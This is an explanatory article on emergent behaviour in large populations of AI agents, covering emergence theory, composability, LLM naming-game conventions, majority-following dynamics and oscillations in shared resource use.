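# Emergent behaviour in large populations of interacting AI agents, and why composability makes the whole system hard to understand

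## What do emergence, composability and total state mean?

Emergent behaviour in a population of AI agents is a pattern in the group as a whole that arises from the way the agents affect one another and is not a property of any single agent. In financial markets, for example, many trading programs can respond to one signal at the same moment and make prices collapse, although no program was designed to cause a collapse. Research on the subject draws on distributed computing, economics and complex-systems science, which studies how large-scale patterns arise from many interacting components. *Large and Complex Systems of Agents*, a teaching curriculum from the Cooperative AI Foundation, suggests as a rough guide that game theory tends to suit a few agents meeting over high stakes, while complex-systems theory tends to suit a very large number of encounters that may each matter little. The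 Foundation also concedes that nobody yet understands emergent behaviour among AI agents well.

People can now easily connect agents to tools, online services and one another, often without the makers of those parts knowing. One claim is that the more freely these parts can connect, the less any one participant knows about the state of the whole system. This claim sounds plausible but is too vague to check as stated.

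### Agents that are only partly independent

An agent here is a program that observes, decides and acts towards a goal over many steps. Most agents now in use run on a large language model. In *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems*, Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues (2026) describe a loop in which the model plans, the surrounding software carries out the action, and the model reads the result before planning again. This loop is what makes the program an agent, unlike a program that answers one question and stops.

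A population is a set of agents that affect one another, directly or through a shared environment. The shared environment is anything that several agents can read or change, such as a code repository, a market, a queue or a message board. Agents can therefore form a population without exchanging messages. When Reid and colleagues consulted companies in mid-2026, they found none deliberately linking agents across several business functions. But they noted that agents working for different people in one company may still encounter each other in documents, calendars and codebases.

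The agents in such a population are usually semi-independent. An operator can start a thousand copies of one agent, and each copy has its own context (the text its model is working from), so two copies may well act differently. But the copies share a model, and if that model tends to misread a date format, most of them will misread it. If their shared instructions are to retry a failed request after sixty seconds, copies whose requests fail at the same time will also retry at the same time. If they use the same search tool and it returns a wrong page, they will all get that page.

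Mixing different models helps less than one might hope. Reid and colleagues cite an evaluation of more than 350 language models by Kim and colleagues. It found that when two models both got a question wrong, they gave the same wrong answer about 60% of the time. Two models choosing at random among three wrong options would agree a third of the time.

Agents that make the same choice because they share a model, instructions or information show correlated behaviour. This is not by itself emergent behaviour, since a thousand agents giving the same wrong answer are only repeating one mistake. Emergent behaviour appears when their choices interact in a shared environment. For example, a thousand agents retrying a request at the same time can bring down a server that could easily have handled any one of the retries.

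### Emergence, with and without surprise

The best-known statement of the general idea comes from physics. In *More Is Different*, Anderson (1972) accepted that all ordinary matter obeys the same basic laws but denied that anyone can therefore work out the world from those laws. One of Anderson's examples compares molecules of increasing size, all governed by the same laws. Ammonia is a pyramid with a nitrogen atom at the tip and three hydrogens at the base. The nitrogen passes through the base and turns the pyramid inside out about 30 billion times a second. Hydrogen phosphide has the same shape and twice the weight, and inverts a tenth as often. Phosphorus trifluoride is heavier still, and nobody had then observed it inverting at a measurable rate. For a sugar molecule of about 40 atoms, it no longer makes sense to expect inversion at all.

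Knowing the laws may not help much in explaining the larger pattern either. Physicists knew all the laws needed to explain superconductivity, the loss of electrical resistance in some very cold materials, 30 years before anyone explained it.

It is unclear how far this carries over to software. Anderson accepted that there may be no useful parallel between the simple physical cases and complex cultural or biological ones, except that taking a system apart is far easier than deriving its behaviour from its parts. The physics is therefore a reason to look for emergent behaviour among agents, but not evidence that it occurs.

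A smaller example of emergence is the mathematician John Conway's Game of Life, which runs on a grid of cells, each alive or dead. At every step, a dead cell with exactly three living neighbours comes alive, and a living cell survives only if it has two or three living neighbours. One arrangement of five living cells, the glider, returns to its original shape every four steps, one cell further along the diagonal. The pattern travels across the grid even though no cell moves and the rules include nothing about movement.

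*Weak Emergence* (Bedau, 1997) used Life to define the idea exactly. The definition applies to a system of parts with a rule for how the parts change from one moment to the next, and external conditions, which include the starting arrangement and any chance events along the way. A large-scale feature of the system is weakly emergent if one can derive it from the rule and the conditions, but only by simulation, which means applying the rule step by step and observing the result. In strong emergence, by contrast, the whole has causal powers that do not work through its parts. Bedau found strong emergence "uncomfortably like magic".

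The path of a lone glider hardly counts as weakly emergent, because working out four steps by hand is enough to predict it for ever. The R pentomino, another arrangement of five cells, is a better example. It keeps changing shape, leaving debris and sending out gliders, and Bedau knew of no way to tell whether it would grow for ever except to run it. It settles down after 1,103 steps. Bedau had no proof that a shortcut is impossible, and based the claim on experience. Both patterns are emergent in the broad sense, since they arise from interaction and belong to no part alone. Weak emergence adds a condition about how much work it takes to find the pattern.

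*Systemic Risks of Interacting AI* (Darius, Hoppe and Aleksandrov, 2025) uses a stricter definition, in which emergent behaviour is behaviour of the whole system that can't be deduced or explained from the behaviour of its single components. If "behaviour" includes how a component responds to its neighbours, this definition excludes everything in Life, because the rule and the starting grid determine every later event. The definition works better as a warning about testing parts in isolation. A cell with no neighbours never produces a glider, and an agent tested alone may never show how it behaves among other agents.

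Another tradition makes emergence depend partly on the observer. In *Testing for Emergence in Artificial Life*, Ronald, Sipper and Capcarrère proposed a test in which a designer specifies local interactions in one language and an observer, who knows the design, describes the running system in another. The behaviour counts as emergent if the link between the two descriptions is not obvious and the observer is surprised. They applied the test to simulated birds that steer by three simple rules about their neighbours and together move as a flock. This was a clear case of emergence in 1987, but they accepted that it might no longer pass, because computer graphics had since made such flocks ordinary.

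Stepney, Polack and Turner object to that consequence in *Engineering Emergence*. Under the surprise test, a glider is emergent only the first time someone sees it, and not even then if a friend has already described it. Their objection seems right. A pattern cannot stop being emergent just because someone has come to expect it, and neither the birds' rules nor the flock changed between 1987 and the later verdict.

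Ronald and Sipper (2001), in *Surprise versus unsurprise*, emphasise how long the surprise lasts. They imagine an engineer who uses artificial evolution to produce a litter-collecting robot. Tests show that it picks up 72% of the litter, so its success is well known, but the engineer still cannot explain how its sensors and motors achieve it. This gap in the engineer's understanding is real and lasting, but it could close without any change in the robot's behaviour. It is cleaner to treat the pattern as a fact about the system, separate from an observer's inability to explain it.

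Rushby, in *On Emergent Misbehavior*, would go further and treat even weak emergence as a reflection of ignorance that disappears once a better theory arrives. Bedau holds that the need to simulate does not depend on who is asking, and that even a vastly faster calculator would have to go through the steps. An operator running a thousand agents can leave the dispute open, because on either view the operator cannot tell from the design alone what the population will do.

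### Connecting parts and reasoning about the whole

Composability is how easily people can connect separately built parts and use them together without involving their makers. It does not guarantee compositionality, which means that the properties of the whole follow from the properties of the parts and the way they fit together.

Household appliances are highly composable because any plug fits any matching socket, but this doesn't ensure that every combination is safe. An extension lead with a 13-amp limit can safely power one 2-kilowatt heater, but two would overload it by drawing about 17 amps on a 230-volt supply.

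A property is compositional if the whole is sure to have it whenever every part does. For example, if no part of a program can open a network connection, the assembled program cannot open one either. Being safe to switch on is not compositional, because parts that are each safe to switch on can form an unsafe whole. The newsletter essay *Compositional components, emergent protocols* quotes Jules Hedges, a researcher in applied category theory, who calls emergent effects the opposite of compositionality. That is a little coarse for agents, because a population may be compositional for some properties and not for others.

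A system can fail even when engineers have carefully checked its parts. Rushby describes engineers who verify that components A and B together deliver one property, and that A and C together deliver another. When they run all three, some behaviour of C that nobody considered disturbs the interaction between A and B. The first property then fails, although every component has met the standard the engineers set for it. There are formal proofs that safety can fail in this way. With agents, the list of components may also change. Reid and colleagues include among their risk factors an agent's ability to pick up new tools and channels while running that nobody considered at the design stage.

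### Total state and local view

The total state of a system is everything that, together with new inputs and chance, determines what the system does next. For a population of agents, it includes their memories, the contents of the shared environment and the messages still in transit. A local view is the part of the total state that one participant can observe. A participant may be an agent, its operator, a user or the maker of a tool.

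Reid and colleagues give an invented example in which a contractor asks a company chatbot for a trip to Sydney. The chatbot passes a plain-text request to a booking agent but leaves out the departure city. The booking agent assumes the traveller is an executive leaving from head office, as is usually the case, and buys a business-class ticket from the wrong airport. Nothing the booking agent could see contradicted its assumption. The contractor could have corrected the assumption at once, but did not see the request.

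Even 100 agents can have too many possible total states to examine one by one. Suppose each agent has two states, "buy" and "wait". The population then has 2^100 joint states, about 1.27 × 10^30, and a computer that examined a billion of them every second would need about 40 trillion years. The size of this number does not by itself show that no participant could grasp the total state.

The count of 2^100 joint states is correct, but a system with many joint states can still be easy to predict. A litre of air holds roughly 2.5 × 10^22 molecules, and if each had only two states, the number of joint states would have more than 10^21 digits. Yet the air obeys Boyle's law: halve the volume at a constant temperature and the pressure doubles. Pressure summarises the whole system in a single number, which is enough for many purposes. The 100 agents may also be easy to summarise. If they are interchangeable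 and all that matters is how many choose "buy", the 2^100 joint states reduce to 101 possible totals. A single agent also has an enormous number of states. A model that reads 1,000 tokens (fragments of words) from a vocabulary of 100,000 can receive 10^5,000 different inputs, so the number of states cannot be what makes a population harder to follow than one of its members.

What matters is whether a summary measure leaves out anything important, and here the semi-independence of agents starts to count. Suppose each of N agents buys with probability one half. If they choose independently, the share of buyers has a standard deviation of 1/(2√N), which is 5 percentage points for 100 agents and half a point for 10,000. Large numbers make the total steady, much as they do in a gas. Now let every pair of choices have a correlation of ρ. The variance of the share becomes

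¼ × [1/N + (1 − 1/N)ρ].

With ρ at 0.2, an illustrative value, the standard deviation for 100 agents is about 23 points and stays above 22 however many agents join, so averaging no longer removes the uncertainty. If some agents have many followers and others have none, the next step also depends on which agents buy, and the total leaves that out.

### What the claim about composability has to say

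We can make the claim testable by comparing two systems that do the same job, one whose parts connect freely and one where the makers of both parts must agree to each connection. A participant gets the same permissions, tools and time in each system. If the claim is true, the participant will know less about the freely connected one. "Know less" could mean any of three things.

Access is how much of the relevant total state the participant can read while it is still current. One could test understanding by asking what would change if somebody removed an agent or altered its instructions. Prediction means forecasting a named quantity over a named period better than a simple rule such as "the next hour will be like this one".

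Seeing a system's total state, predicting its behaviour and explaining that behaviour are different abilities, and a person can have one without the others. Someone watching the R pentomino in the Game of Life can see every cell and knows the whole rule, but can predict the outcome only by running it. Even then, as Bedau points out, the simulation can be too long and too full of accidental detail for anyone to understand why it ended as it did. An engineer, however, can predict the pressure of a gas well without seeing any molecules. Prediction can also be easier than explanation. In *Strong Emergence Arising from Weak Emergence*, Schmickl (2022) tried mean-field models of Life, in which each part responds to the population average. Once fitted to simulation data, these models easily predicted the grid's large-scale properties, while a model built up from the individual cells failed to do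 so.

The claim therefore needs separate evidence on each count, and loss of access would not by itself establish the other two. Whether full access would be enough for prediction is a further question. If a participant can see ten agents and the population grows from ten to a thousand, the visible share falls from 100% to 1%. This counts as a loss of access only if the other 990 agents affect something the participant needs to determine, such as whether a queue will overload within the hour.

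The claim could also be false. Reid and colleagues recommend that agents pass information to one another in a fixed format, partly because each handover is then a convenient place to add logs and checks. A common format also makes it easier to connect parts from different makers. If the format improves record-keeping more than it increases composability, participants in the more composable system could see more of the whole.

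## How can a group settle on something its members do not prefer?

A population of AI agents can agree on an option that most of its members would not choose alone. It can also repeatedly settle on the same option even when no member has an initial preference. Here, preferring an option only means picking it more often than an equivalent alternative. Researchers have found both effects in small artificial games, where they can compare how an agent chooses alone with what the group does.

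### The naming game

The naming game is a model of how a population comes to share a word when nobody is in charge. *Microscopic dynamics of consensus formation in multi-agent LLM Naming Games* (De Nobili, Iyer and colleagues, 2026) describes the classical version. Each agent starts with an empty list of words. At every step, a randomly chosen speaker says a word from its list to a randomly chosen listener, or makes one up if its list is empty. If the listener already has that word, both delete all their others. If not, the listener adds it. The lists grow at first, then agents begin to share words, and finally one word rapidly takes over. The number of conversations this takes grows as N^(3/2), where N is the number of agents, so a population 100 times larger needs about 1,000 times as many.

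*Emergent Social Conventions and Collective Bias in LLM Populations* (Ashery, Aiello and Baronchelli, 2024; published in *Science Advances* in 2025) replaced these fixed rules with language models. Two agents, paired at random, each choose a name from the same pool without seeing the other's choice. If the names match, both gain 100 points, and if they differ, both lose 50. Each agent's prompt lists both choices and the points from its last five encounters. Each agent is instructed to maximise its own points. The prompt does not mention a population, and nobody rewards the group for agreeing.

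Groups of 24 agents choosing from ten names settled on a shared name with all four models tested. With three of the models, they did so by round 15, where a round has as many encounters as there are agents. Groups of 200 also agreed, in about the same number of rounds.

### How neutral agents produce a biased group

The names were single letters, and groups settled on some far more often than others even though all were worth the same. When agents could choose from the whole alphabet, this happened because they were individually biased. They overwhelmingly picked A before they had any memory, and groups always settled on A. But groups also favoured one letter when the only options were Q and M, even though no model's first choice differed measurably from an even split.

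The imbalance comes from the way a model responds to its memory. Ashery and colleagues followed Llama 3.1 70B, an open model from Meta, through its first three encounters. In the first it picks M 50.8% of the time, which over 10,000 trials is consistent with a fair coin. An agent nearly always repeats its name after a match and switches after a mismatch, so the second encounter is still evenly split. The bias appears after two mismatches in a row. An agent that played M and met Q, then played Q and met M, next picks M 84.8% of the time. An agent with the same history but the letters swapped picks Q only 45.1% of the time, though the two rates would be equal if the model treated the letters alike. Averaged over the histories an agent is likely to have by then, M comes up about 56% of the time at the third encounter. Agents then meet M more often, so more of their matches are on M, and they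 repeat the name that matched.

A test of one agent with an empty memory cannot find this bias. A tester could find it by giving a single agent invented histories, but would have to think of doing so.

A determined minority can also move a group away from what it has agreed on. Ashery and colleagues started populations in complete agreement on one name, then added agents that always play the other. The share needed to flip the group ranged from 2% (one agent in a population of 48) to 67%, depending on the model and on which name the group held. Llama 3.1 groups that began on the weaker name switched even without any such agents. In experiments with people, the threshold has been about 25%.

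Barrie and Törnberg (2025) object in *Emergent LLM behaviors are observationally equivalent to data leakage* that nobody can distinguish these results from those of models that saw the naming game in their training data. The experimenters answer in *Reply to "Emergent LLM behaviors are observationally equivalent to data leakage"* (2025) that the strength and direction of the bias differ between models, which is hard to explain by memorised knowledge of the game. The objection weakens any claim that the agents invent conventions from scratch. It matters less to someone deploying a group, because agents that learned from textbooks to repeat whatever last worked could still drift towards M.

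### What changes as the group grows

Flint, Aiello and colleagues (2026), in *Group size effects and collective misalignment in LLM multi-agent systems*, varied the number of players in the same game. They reduced the choice to two words, using eleven pairs from a benchmark of social stereotypes, such as {her, his} and {old, young}. Every population consisted of copies of one model, either OpenAI's GPT-4o, Meta's Llama 3.1 70B, Microsoft's Phi-4 or Qwen's QwQ-32B. For each model and pair, they ran 1,000 games with 24 agents and compared the winning words with the choices of a single agent that had no memory.

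Interaction could amplify, create or reverse a lean, depending on the pair of words the agents chose between. With {American, Mexican}, single agents leaned towards "Mexican", and groups of Llama agents and groups of GPT-4o agents both amplified that lean. With {White, African}, single agents were neutral, but groups developed a lean towards "African". With {straight, gay}, single agents leaned towards "straight", but groups mostly settled on "gay". A classical naming game whose agents have a fixed lean can produce only amplification, because creation and reversal need agents whose lean depends on what they remember.

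Models that look alike when tested alone can settle on different options in groups. When the choice was between "her" and "his", single agents of all four models had nearly identical tendencies, but Qwen and Phi groups settled on "her" and GPT-4o and Llama groups on "his".

The outcome became more certain as the groups grew. When GPT-4o agents chose between "White" and "African", the share of games that ended on "African" rose from 0.599 with three agents (0.626 in the preprint) to 0.720 with ten, 0.981 with 100 and 1.00 with 1,000. Beyond a critical size, every game that reaches agreement ends on the same word. That size was two agents for Llama choosing between "short" and "tall", and about 10,000 for Qwen choosing between "Black" and "White".

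The size of a group can also change which word it favours. Llama agents lean towards "straight" when asked alone, and switch to favouring "gay" only in groups of six or more. A developer who tested a single agent and then a group of five would have missed the reversal.

The word a small group settles on depends heavily on luck. If a few early encounters happen to match on one word, that word soon fills most of the agents' memories. In a large group such accidents average out, and a slight but systematic lean remains. If 24 agents choose independently and each has an even chance of picking a given word, the share picking it has a standard deviation of about 10 percentage points. Chance can therefore easily hide an early lean of six points, like the one towards M, among 24 agents, but almost never among 10,000.

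Flint and colleagues simulated 10,000 agents by collecting the model's word probabilities in advance. An agent that chooses between two words and remembers up to five encounters can be in only 1,365 memory states, because each encounter adds one of four combinations of words. They prompted the model with each state and stored the probabilities it gave the two words. In the simulations, including all the largest, agents drew their choices from these probabilities without live model calls.

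The table seems to be a fair stand-in for the live model in this game. In the preprint, Flint, Aiello and colleagues (2025) compared the table with live answers from Phi-4 for 64 memory states, asking the model 1,000 times in each. Four of the 64 differed at the 5% significance level, where about three would be expected by chance. Live groups also gave results similar to the table's in the three cases the team compared. But the table leaves out anything a running agent might do besides choose a word.

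### Predicting a large group from one agent's choices

For very large populations Flint and colleagues also wrote down an equation. It is a mean-field model, built on population averages, and it follows x_k, the share of agents whose memory is in state k:

dx_k/dt = −x_k + Σ_i Σ_j x_i x_j P_k(i, j).

The double sum is the rate at which agents arrive in state k, added up over all pairs of states. If agents meet at random, x_i x_j is the chance that an agent in state i meets one in state j, and P_k(i, j) is the chance that the first agent then ends up in state k. The term −x_k is the rate at which agents leave state k, since each encounter rewrites its participants' memories. An agent whose memory does not change counts as both leaving and arriving, so the two cancel.

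The values of P_k(i, j) come from the table of choices. If q(i) is the chance that an agent in state i says the first word, both agents say it with probability q(i)q(j). Only the first agent says it with probability q(i)[1 − q(j)], and the other two cases follow similarly. Each case adds a particular pair of words to the memory, pushes out the oldest pair if the memory is full, and so leads to exactly one new state.

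The population stops changing when as many agents enter each state as leave it. This happens when every memory contains only the first word, or only the second, provided that agents with such a memory always repeat the word. A small disturbance may still push the population away from either agreement. To check this, Flint and colleagues calculated the largest eigenvalue of the equation near each agreement, which is negative if small disturbances die away and positive if they grow.

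For Llama with {straight, gay}, the number is 0.255 for "straight" and −0.060 for "gay", so a large population that agreed on "straight" would drift away from it, while agreement on "gay" would last. For GPT-4o with {White, African}, both numbers are negative, so agreement on either word would last. Which word the population settles on depends on where it starts, and starting with empty memories leads to "African". For Llama with {less, more}, both numbers are positive, and large populations never settle on either word.

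The winning word is a property of the group that no agent shows alone. Yet anyone with the 1,365 probabilities can calculate it for a large population without observing any of its members. Emergent behaviour can therefore be predictable, and here it is easier to predict for 10,000 agents than for ten. The calculation assumes that the agents are identical, their responses are known and they meet at random.

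### The pull of the majority

*AI Agents Can Coordinate Beyond Human Scale* (De Marzo, Castellano and Garcia, 2025) used a simpler task. Each agent holds one of two meaningless options, with the population split evenly at the start. At each step, one agent sees a list of what all the others hold and picks again. It has no memory and gets no reward for agreeing. The researchers swapped the two labels at random during the simulation to cancel any bias towards one label.

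Let m be the lead of the first option: the share of agents holding it minus the share holding the other. It is 0 for an even split and 1 or −1 for full agreement. In nine of the ten models, the chance that an agent picks the first option closely followed

P(m) = ½[tanh(βm) + 1],

where tanh is an S-shaped function that runs from −1 to 1. The researchers call β the majority force. At β = 0 an agent tosses a coin, and the larger β is, the more reliably it joins the majority. Physicists use the same formula in a simple model of a magnet, where each atom tends to line up with the average of the others.

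From this one can work out what becomes of a small lead. Score the first option as +1 and the second as −1. An agent that picks again scores tanh(βm) on average, and it replaces a choice that scored m on average. If every agent picks once per unit of time, the lead changes at the rate

dm/dt = tanh(βm) − m.

Suppose that 55% of the agents hold the first option and 45% the second, so that m = 0.1. With β = 0.8, tanh(0.08) is about 0.080, so the lead initially shrinks at a rate of 0.020 and eventually disappears. With β = 1.5, tanh(0.15) is about 0.149, so the lead at first grows at a rate of 0.049. It stops growing when tanh(1.5m) equals m, at about 0.86, when 93% of the agents hold the first option. A small lead grows only if β is greater than 1. The rule favours neither option, so if the second had started with the same lead, 93% would have ended up holding it instead.

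Full agreement needs a stronger pull than this, and the pull must increase with the number of agents. When nearly everyone holds one option, the chance that an agent picks the other is about e^(−2β), so a group of N agents contains roughly N × e^(−2β) dissenters at any moment. The group is likely to become unanimous soon only if that number is about one or less, so β must be at least ½ ln N. De Marzo and colleagues derived the same threshold from the size of the random fluctuations. The time to reach unanimity grows only with the logarithm of N above this threshold, but it grows exponentially below it, and in practice the group never becomes unanimous.

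In most of the models tested, β itself falls as the group grows. The group reaches its critical size when the falling β meets the rising threshold. The estimated critical size is about 30 agents for Llama 3 70B, 80 for GPT-4o and 1,000 for GPT-4 Turbo. For Claude 3.5 Sonnet, β was still well above the threshold at 1,000 agents, the largest group tested.

A group can have a very large majority without being unanimous. At β = 2, a group of 50 has about one dissenter on average and will often be unanimous. A group of 1,000 at the same β has about 20 dissenters and will almost never be unanimous, though 98% of its members agree. The majority disappears only when β falls below 1.

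The critical size rose with a model's score on a general knowledge test, and for the strongest models it exceeded the roughly 200 people who can supposedly hold together as an informal group. This comparison is loose, because people in groups do much more than read a list of votes. In ScienceAlert's *1000 AI agents started agreeing without anyone telling them to*, De Marzo said that the agents meet one basic requirement for cooperation, but that this does not prove they can yet handle complicated joint work.

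### Majorities that hold against their members' bias

Real choices are seldom between meaningless labels. De Marzo, Bellina and colleagues (2026), in *Conformity Generates Collective Misalignment in AI Agents Societies*, kept the task but gave agents pairs of opinions, such as "renewable energy" and "fossil fuels" or "cats" and "dogs". They tested 100 pairs on nine models. The formula still fitted almost everywhere once they added a term h for the agent's own bias:

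P(m) = ½{tanh[β(m + h)] + 1}.

A positive h favours the first option. The majority and the bias can now favour different options, and the outcome depends on how strong each is and on where the group starts.

Take β = 1.5 and h = 0.1. Facing an even split, an agent picks the first option 57% of the time. But if the group starts with 90% on the second option, it stays there. The lead settles at about −0.75, with 88% of the agents holding an option that each of them would be less likely to pick if the group were evenly divided. Raise h to 0.2 and the same starting point no longer holds: the group crosses over, and about 97% end up on the first option. The researchers derived the largest bias that a majority can overrule:

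h_c = √(1 − 1/β) − (1/β) artanh √(1 − 1/β),

where artanh is the inverse of tanh. At β = 1.5 it is 0.14, which is why a bias of 0.1 loses and one of 0.2 wins. At β = 2 it is 0.27, so a model that follows majorities more closely can be held to options it disfavours more strongly.

This happened with fifty agents running Google's Gemma 3 27B. When they started evenly split between "gender self-identification" and "biological sex classification", they always moved towards the first, but when 90% started on the second, virtually every run ended there. With "renewable energy" and "fossil fuels", the group returned to renewable energy from any starting point. For Gemma 3 27B, more than 60% of the opinion pairs fell within the range where a disfavoured majority can persist, compared with about 60% for Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite and about 30% for GPT-5 mini. A further test used 20 pairs per model and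 started each group with 95% on the disfavoured side. The formula correctly separated the pairs where the group stayed on that side from those where it went back.

Temporarily adding agents to a group can have a lasting effect on its opinion. When the researchers added 35 stubborn agents, which never changed their opinion, to the 50 Gemma agents and later removed them, the 50 kept the new opinion. Two populations with identical members and instructions can therefore hold opposite opinions because of their different histories, even though no agent remembers what happened. An operator who knew only the current members and their settings could not tell which opinion the group held. With "renewable energy" and "non-renewable energy", however, even 225 stubborn agents had no lasting effect.

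"Misalignment" in the title means that the group's opinion goes against the agents' bias, not that the opinion is harmful; the list of pairs includes tea and coffee. The researchers put these groups in the disfavoured opinion or pushed them towards it, whereas the populations in the naming game started with empty memories and reversed their members' leanings unaided.

### Why size prevents agreement in one experiment and settles it in another

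De Marzo and colleagues find that agreement fails above a critical group size, while Flint and colleagues find that the result becomes more certain as groups grow. The two teams set different tasks and measured different things, so their findings do not necessarily conflict.

| | Naming game (Flint and colleagues) | Majority task (De Marzo and colleagues) |
|---|---|---|
| What an agent sees | Its own last five encounters | The current choice of every other agent |
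| Reward | Points for matching a partner | None |
| Bias towards a label | Left in place | Cancelled by swapping the labels |
| What the researchers measured | Which word wins | Whether everyone agrees in a reasonable time |

In the naming game, the prompt is the same length whether there are ten agents or 10,000, so an agent's behaviour does not change with the size of the group. With enough agents, chance averages out and the model's small remaining biases determine which name wins. In the majority task, each additional agent adds a line to the prompt, and agents running on most of the models tested followed the majority less strongly as the list grew. The researchers had also removed the biases that could have favoured one side. Even with a constant β, complete agreement becomes harder as the group grows, because more agents might dissent.

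Flint and colleagues limit their claim of a certain winner to populations that can reach agreement. Their large Llama groups failed to agree on {old, young} and {less, more}, so those failures do not contradict the claim.

The decline in β may be specific to certain models. When De Marzo and colleagues tested Gemma 3 27B, Qwen3 32B and GPT-5 mini in groups of 20 to 500 agents for the conformity study, β stayed level or rose slightly, and the agents' own bias tended to shrink. None of these papers varies one feature of the task at a time, so we can't tell how much of the difference comes from what the agents see and how much from memory, reward or the model.

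### Networks, newer models and mixed groups

In all these experiments, any agent could meet or see any other. Passaro, Flint and colleagues (2026), in *Network topology shapes consensus and vulnerability in LLM populations*, used the stored choices of the same four models to simulate networks of 1,000 to 100,000 agents, where each agent interacts only with its neighbours. In 40 of the 42 combinations of model and word pair that always reached agreement, the same word won on every kind of network. The two exceptions were both word pairs tested with GPT-4o. With {she, he}, "she" won every game among 10,000 agents that could all meet, but "he" won 95% of games when each agent had four fixed neighbours. The reversal grew stronger in larger populations, so chance does not explain it.

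The mean-field equation treats the memories of any two agents who meet as unrelated, so it cannot represent neighbours whose memories become related through repeated meetings. Such meetings can even help a population agree. On some sparse networks, Llama populations reached agreement on one of the two word pairs that large populations had otherwise never settled.

The network matters even more when a minority of agents never change their word. On the most uneven network Passaro and colleagues tried, these agents had to make up a median of 16% of the population to overturn an agreement when placed at random, 3% when placed in the best-connected positions, and 35% when placed in the least connected. The number of such agents is therefore not enough to predict whether they will succeed.

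Most of these results come from models released in 2024 or earlier. The conformity study includes GPT-5 mini and Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, but with step-by-step reasoning switched off or set to the minimum, so it does not show how models behave when they reason before answering. *Benchmarking large language model agent societies against human behavioural distributions* (2026) ran a naming game on twelve models. In five of them, the agents matched in all of the first twenty encounters, always on the first name in the list, when chance would give one match in ten. Those agents shared a default before they had influenced one another, so their agreement is correlated behaviour rather than an emergent convention. For seven of the models, the benchmark could estimate how large a determined minority must be to change the group's choice, and none of the estimates fell in the human range of 21 to 25%.

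Temperature, the setting that controls how random a model's output is, can also affect the outcome. Flint and colleagues found much the same effects at different temperatures, but De Nobili and colleagues found that temperature changed the result in a version of the game where a listener only answers yes or no to a proposed word. Groups of 150 agents running the small model Phi-3 14B agreed quickly at a high temperature. At the lowest temperature, the groups still had about seven competing words after 90,000 encounters. Their listeners rejected about a quarter of the words they already had on their lists, and the lists grew too long for one word to take over.

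Flint and colleagues also stress that their task is narrow. The bias they measure is the gap between what single agents favour and what the group settles on, not a departure from human values, and a model may favour different options in a richer conversation. When agents could add short reasons for their choices, bias still appeared among neutral agents and still grew with group size, but the team has not yet mapped when reversals occur in that version.

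Every population in these studies consisted of copies of one model, so it is still an open question whether mixing models would cancel the biases. Across the 100 opinion pairs in the conformity study, most models leaned in the same direction, which suggests that a mixed group would keep much of the shared bias. But with {her, his} in the naming game, two models' groups settled on one word and two on the other, and those results do not show which word a mixture of the four would choose.

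## What happens when many similar agents share a resource or a market?

In the naming game, agents gained by choosing the same word as their partner. Agents that share a server or a market often have the opposite incentive, because an option gets worse as more of them choose it. If the agents are alike, they all judge the same option to be best, and it stops being the best once they all choose it.

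### Chasing the shorter queue

Suppose 100 identical agents use two identical servers, A and B, and each wants the less crowded one. A status page shows 40 agents on A and 60 on B. The 60 agents on B all move, so A now has 100 agents and B has none. When the page next updates, all 100 move to B, and they keep switching servers together after each update. Moving just ten agents from B to A at the start would have balanced the load. Each agent read the page correctly and made a choice that would have been right if the others had stayed put.

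Too many agents can switch even if they don't all move at once. If each agent reconsiders at a random moment and sees the current numbers, the first ten move and the rest stay put. But if the numbers are a minute old and each agent reconsiders once a minute on average, about 63% of the 60 agents on B will reconsider before the first move shows up on the page. About 38 agents will therefore move, leaving 78 users on A and 22 on B.

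In 1988, Huberman and Hogg used the term "computational ecologies" for large populations of programs that compete for resources using imperfect and delayed information. Billard (2013), in *Learning in Multi-Level Stochastic Games with Delayed Information*, summarises their finding that the use of a resource can settle down, oscillate or become chaotic. Chaotic use never repeats, and a tiny difference at the start eventually leads to a completely different course. Kephart, Hogg and Huberman showed in 1989 that simulated agents behaved as the equations predicted.

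How much harm the swings do depends on the resource. Klein, Metzler and Bar-Yam (2008) simulated 20 users choosing between two servers in *Handling Resource Oscillations Through Selective Misinformation*. A job took an average of 160 units of time with current information and 167 with information 100 units old, a fairly small increase. In another version, each new arrival got a worse place, as in a cinema that fills from the best seats. The same delay reduced the average quality of a place from 9.6 to 7.6, on a scale where the best place scores 15.

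### How old the information can be

Youssefmir and Huberman, in *Clustered Volatility in Multiagent Dynamics*, give the basic equation for two resources. Let f be the share of agents using the first resource and α the rate at which an agent reconsiders its choice. Then

df/dt = α[ρ(f) − f],

where ρ(f) is the chance that an agent picks the first resource when it reconsiders. That chance depends on the payoffs of the two resources, G₁ and G₂, and on σ, the size of the random error in an agent's estimate of each:

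ρ(f) = ½{1 + erf([G₁(f) − G₂(1 − f)]/2σ)}.

Here erf is an S-shaped function much like the tanh in the majority task. If information arrives after a delay τ, agents respond to the share at time t − τ, so ρ is calculated from that earlier value of f.

In their example, G₁(f) = 4 + 7f − 5.333f², and the second resource pays 7 minus three times the share using it. The payoffs are equal when 75% of the agents use the first resource. With σ = 0.25, errors in the agents' estimates shift the balance to about 70%. Near that point, each extra percentage point of users lowers the chance of choosing the first resource by about 3.4 points. Call this number k. If k is below 1, disturbances die away however old the information is. If k is above 1, the balance becomes unstable once

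ατ > arccos(−1/k)/√(k² − 1).

For k = 3.4 the right-hand side is just under 0.6. Agents that reconsider once a minute on average can therefore cope with information up to about 35 seconds old, but agents that reconsider once a second need it to be no more than about 0.6 seconds old. The tolerable delay is proportional to the average time between reconsiderations. Billard found the same in a game between two learning agents, which can tolerate ten times the delay if they learn a tenth as fast.

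The system is more stable when agents are less accurate. Raising σ to 1 in the same example lowers k to about 0.7, so oscillations die out however long the delay. But the equilibrium moves to 62%, further from the 75% at which payoffs are equal.

Oscillations can also be easy to miss. Billard points out that separate runs drift out of step, so averaging them eventually cancels out the swings in each run.

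### How varied responses calm the swings

If each of the 60 agents on server B moves with a probability of one in six, ten will move on average, with a standard deviation of about three, and the servers will end up nearly balanced. All the agents can follow this rule as long as their random choices are independent. Copies of a language model may not choose independently, and if they all reason their way to the same answer, either all 60 will move or none will.

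Agents can also differ in the information they use. In *Controlling Chaos in Distributed Systems*, Hogg and Huberman (1991) let higher-earning strategies gain followers at the expense of the others, which turned a nearly uniform population into a varied one and removed the chaos. Youssefmir and Huberman show an example with 100 strategies, each using information of a different age, from 5 to 45 time units. At first 99% of the agents use the freshest information, and the system is chaotic. It settles down as agents switch strategies, because agents using information of different ages don't all rush to the same resource together. Since nearly everyone began with the freshest information, the stable population uses older information on average than the initial one did.

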